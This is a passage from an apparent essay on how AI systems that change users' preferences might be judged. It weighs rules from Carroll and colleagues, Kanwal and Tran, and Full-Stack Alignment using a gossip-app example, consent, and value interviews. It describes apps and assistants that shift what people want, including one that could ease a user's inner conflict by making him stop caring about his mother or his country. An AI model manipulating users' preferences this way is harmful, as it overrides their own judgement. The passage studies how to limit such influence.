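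If the woman's tastes would have stayed the same without the app, the rule excludes gossip. It also excludes a tutor who gives a child a taste for mathematics, and therapy that changes what a patient wants. In the examples given, the rule usually permits only inaction. A milder rule evaluates each period by the ranking the person would have held by then if left alone. The poet's assistant satisfies this rule, because without the assistant he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

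Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that lets a system influence someone's ranking, but only through policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every ranking the person could come to have. The system picks one of these policies that can't be improved according to one ranking without becoming worse according to another. The rule resembles the unanimity in Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, but it applies to possible future rankings and always compares a policy with inaction.

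To apply it, we have to know what doing nothing is worth. Suppose the woman goes for a walk whenever the app is off, and a walk has the same value for her under either ranking. The last three columns show whether each plan is acceptable for different per-period values of a walk.

| Plan | Total by first ranking | Total by later ranking | Walk worth 0 | Walk worth 1 | Walk worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
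| All news | 4 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| One period of each | 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| All gossip | 2 | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |

If walks are worth nothing, the rule makes all three plans acceptable. If a walk is worth 2, the app should stay off. The middle case is the strangest, because the rule forbids the app to show only news on account of a ranking that she would acquire only by seeing gossip. If the app showed her only news, she would never have that ranking.

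Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious. They suggest that if it permits only inaction, people should ask whether to build the system at all. That is good advice for a gossip app but less helpful for a doctor or a government, whose inaction can also change what people want.

### Asking for consent

An alternative is to ask the woman. Before she has seen any gossip, she will say she prefers news, but afterwards she may say she is glad the app introduced her to gossip. A designer who controls when the app asks can therefore get either answer.

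Kanwal and Tran include later approval among their conditions for acceptable influence. Influence passes their test, *reflective endorsement*, if the person, judging everything that happened by the preferences they have at the end, does not strongly prefer another course that was readily available. The unhappy poet's case would fail this test, but the all-news and all-gossip plans would both pass, because each leaves the woman preferring what she got.

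Asking her about the change itself would be more informative, for example whether she wants to come to care more about gossip than news. Her answer may differ from what she would click on next, just as a smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions evaluate events, not changes from one reward function to another.

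A person's consent to a change in her preferences does not always settle whether to make it. She may have no view until an app asks for her consent, like someone who has never thought about how to price a noise, and the wording of the request may then influence her answer. She may also accept every small step towards a change she would have refused as a whole, as Quinn's self-torturer accepts each small increase in pain.

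People can also withdraw their consent. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a woman named Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. Her first instruction deserves some weight because she gave it with this situation in mind. But if it bound her forever, she could never change her mind. As a compromise, the assistant might wait a day before accepting the new instruction, which would help show whether her view of her health has changed or she was only hungry. Alice might reasonably want a say in how long the delay lasts.

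### Judging how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran think systems that deal with people over long periods will inevitably influence their preferences, so they propose limits on that influence. Besides requiring reflective endorsement, they say a system should keep its influence within bounds, and should not set a person's wants, goals and values against one another or increase the errors in beliefs that shape what the person wants. They also want the system to protect a person's future options when it is unsure of that person's preferences.

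One proposal for limiting influence is to measure the distance between the average preferences a system would produce and those a baseline would produce. The baseline is often inaction, but for an educational system it could be a human tutor. In the gossip case, suppose the woman scores news and gossip (2, 1) at first and (0, 5) later. Gossip has then moved her 2 + 4 = 6 from where she began, so a limit of 5 would forbid it.

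Using averages can hide a large influence. Suppose an app is equally likely to turn someone with no political leaning into a committed supporter of the left, at −10, or of the right, at +10. His average position is still 0, so by this measure the app has no influence. Comparing the full range of possible results with the baseline would avoid this mistake. Kanwal and Tran also cap the distance at each moment to limit the speed of change, but the distance shows how far someone has moved from the baseline, not how fast. With a cap of 7, the app could change the woman's ranking completely in one period.

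The condition about inner conflict is risky for someone like Sartre's student. An assistant could reduce the conflict between his devotion to his mother and his loyalty to his country by gradually making him stop caring about one of them. The condition about false beliefs is easier to defend, since a helper can respect it without knowing how the person should rank anything. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier finding that students' educational preferences can rest on mistaken theories of learning, and can change when someone corrects those theories. But this condition would not protect the woman from gossip that was true.

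Kanwal and Tran present their conditions as one possible set, not the only correct one. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They also leave open how to represent preferences, how to measure distance and where to set the limits, and those decisions would largely determine what the framework permits.

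*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person's ranking leaves out what we need to judge a change in it. Someone may put a career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the ranking is the same either way. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would also represent the reasons behind what people care about. Such models should help to distinguish a change that someone would endorse on reflection from one that results from pressure or manipulation.

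They object that corrected and idealized preferences depend on judgements from outside the preferences, such as what counts as full information. They are right, but their own test has a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide what kind of reflection counts. They acknowledge that they need an account of what values are, and they hope to ground the test in philosophical work on moral learning. They also describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, and Kanwal and Tran criticize it for lacking a mechanism for training or controlling a system.

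Edelman (2021) had already sketched, in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, one way to collect the extra information. In the paper's example, Janet takes a soul-crushing job because her children need to eat, and she also believes in taking responsibility for her family. An interviewer would ask which options she considered and what she was looking for when she found them. If she had been looking for ways to take responsibility, she would probably have considered many things besides jobs, and her choice would express that value. If she had been looking for any job that would feed her children, Edelman would not count her choice as expressing her values.

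To find out whether taking responsibility is one of her values or only a means to something else, the interviewer could ask whether she would gladly let a clone do it for her. Edelman admits that such interviews require more self-knowledge and eloquence than choosing does, and that their results are harder to verify. Another reason for caution is that people in experiments have sincerely explained choices they never made.

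Janet's choice should also count for something. She is better off with the job than without it, however little it expresses her values, and a government that closed the firm because of her interview would harm her. It would be better to use the interview, as Edelman also suggests, to ask whether she wishes she had different options. That question can help when nobody knows how a person ranks the options, or when the person has no ranking. An adviser who can't tell Sartre's student whether to put his mother or his country first may still be able to find someone to look after her, or persuade the resistance group to take him.
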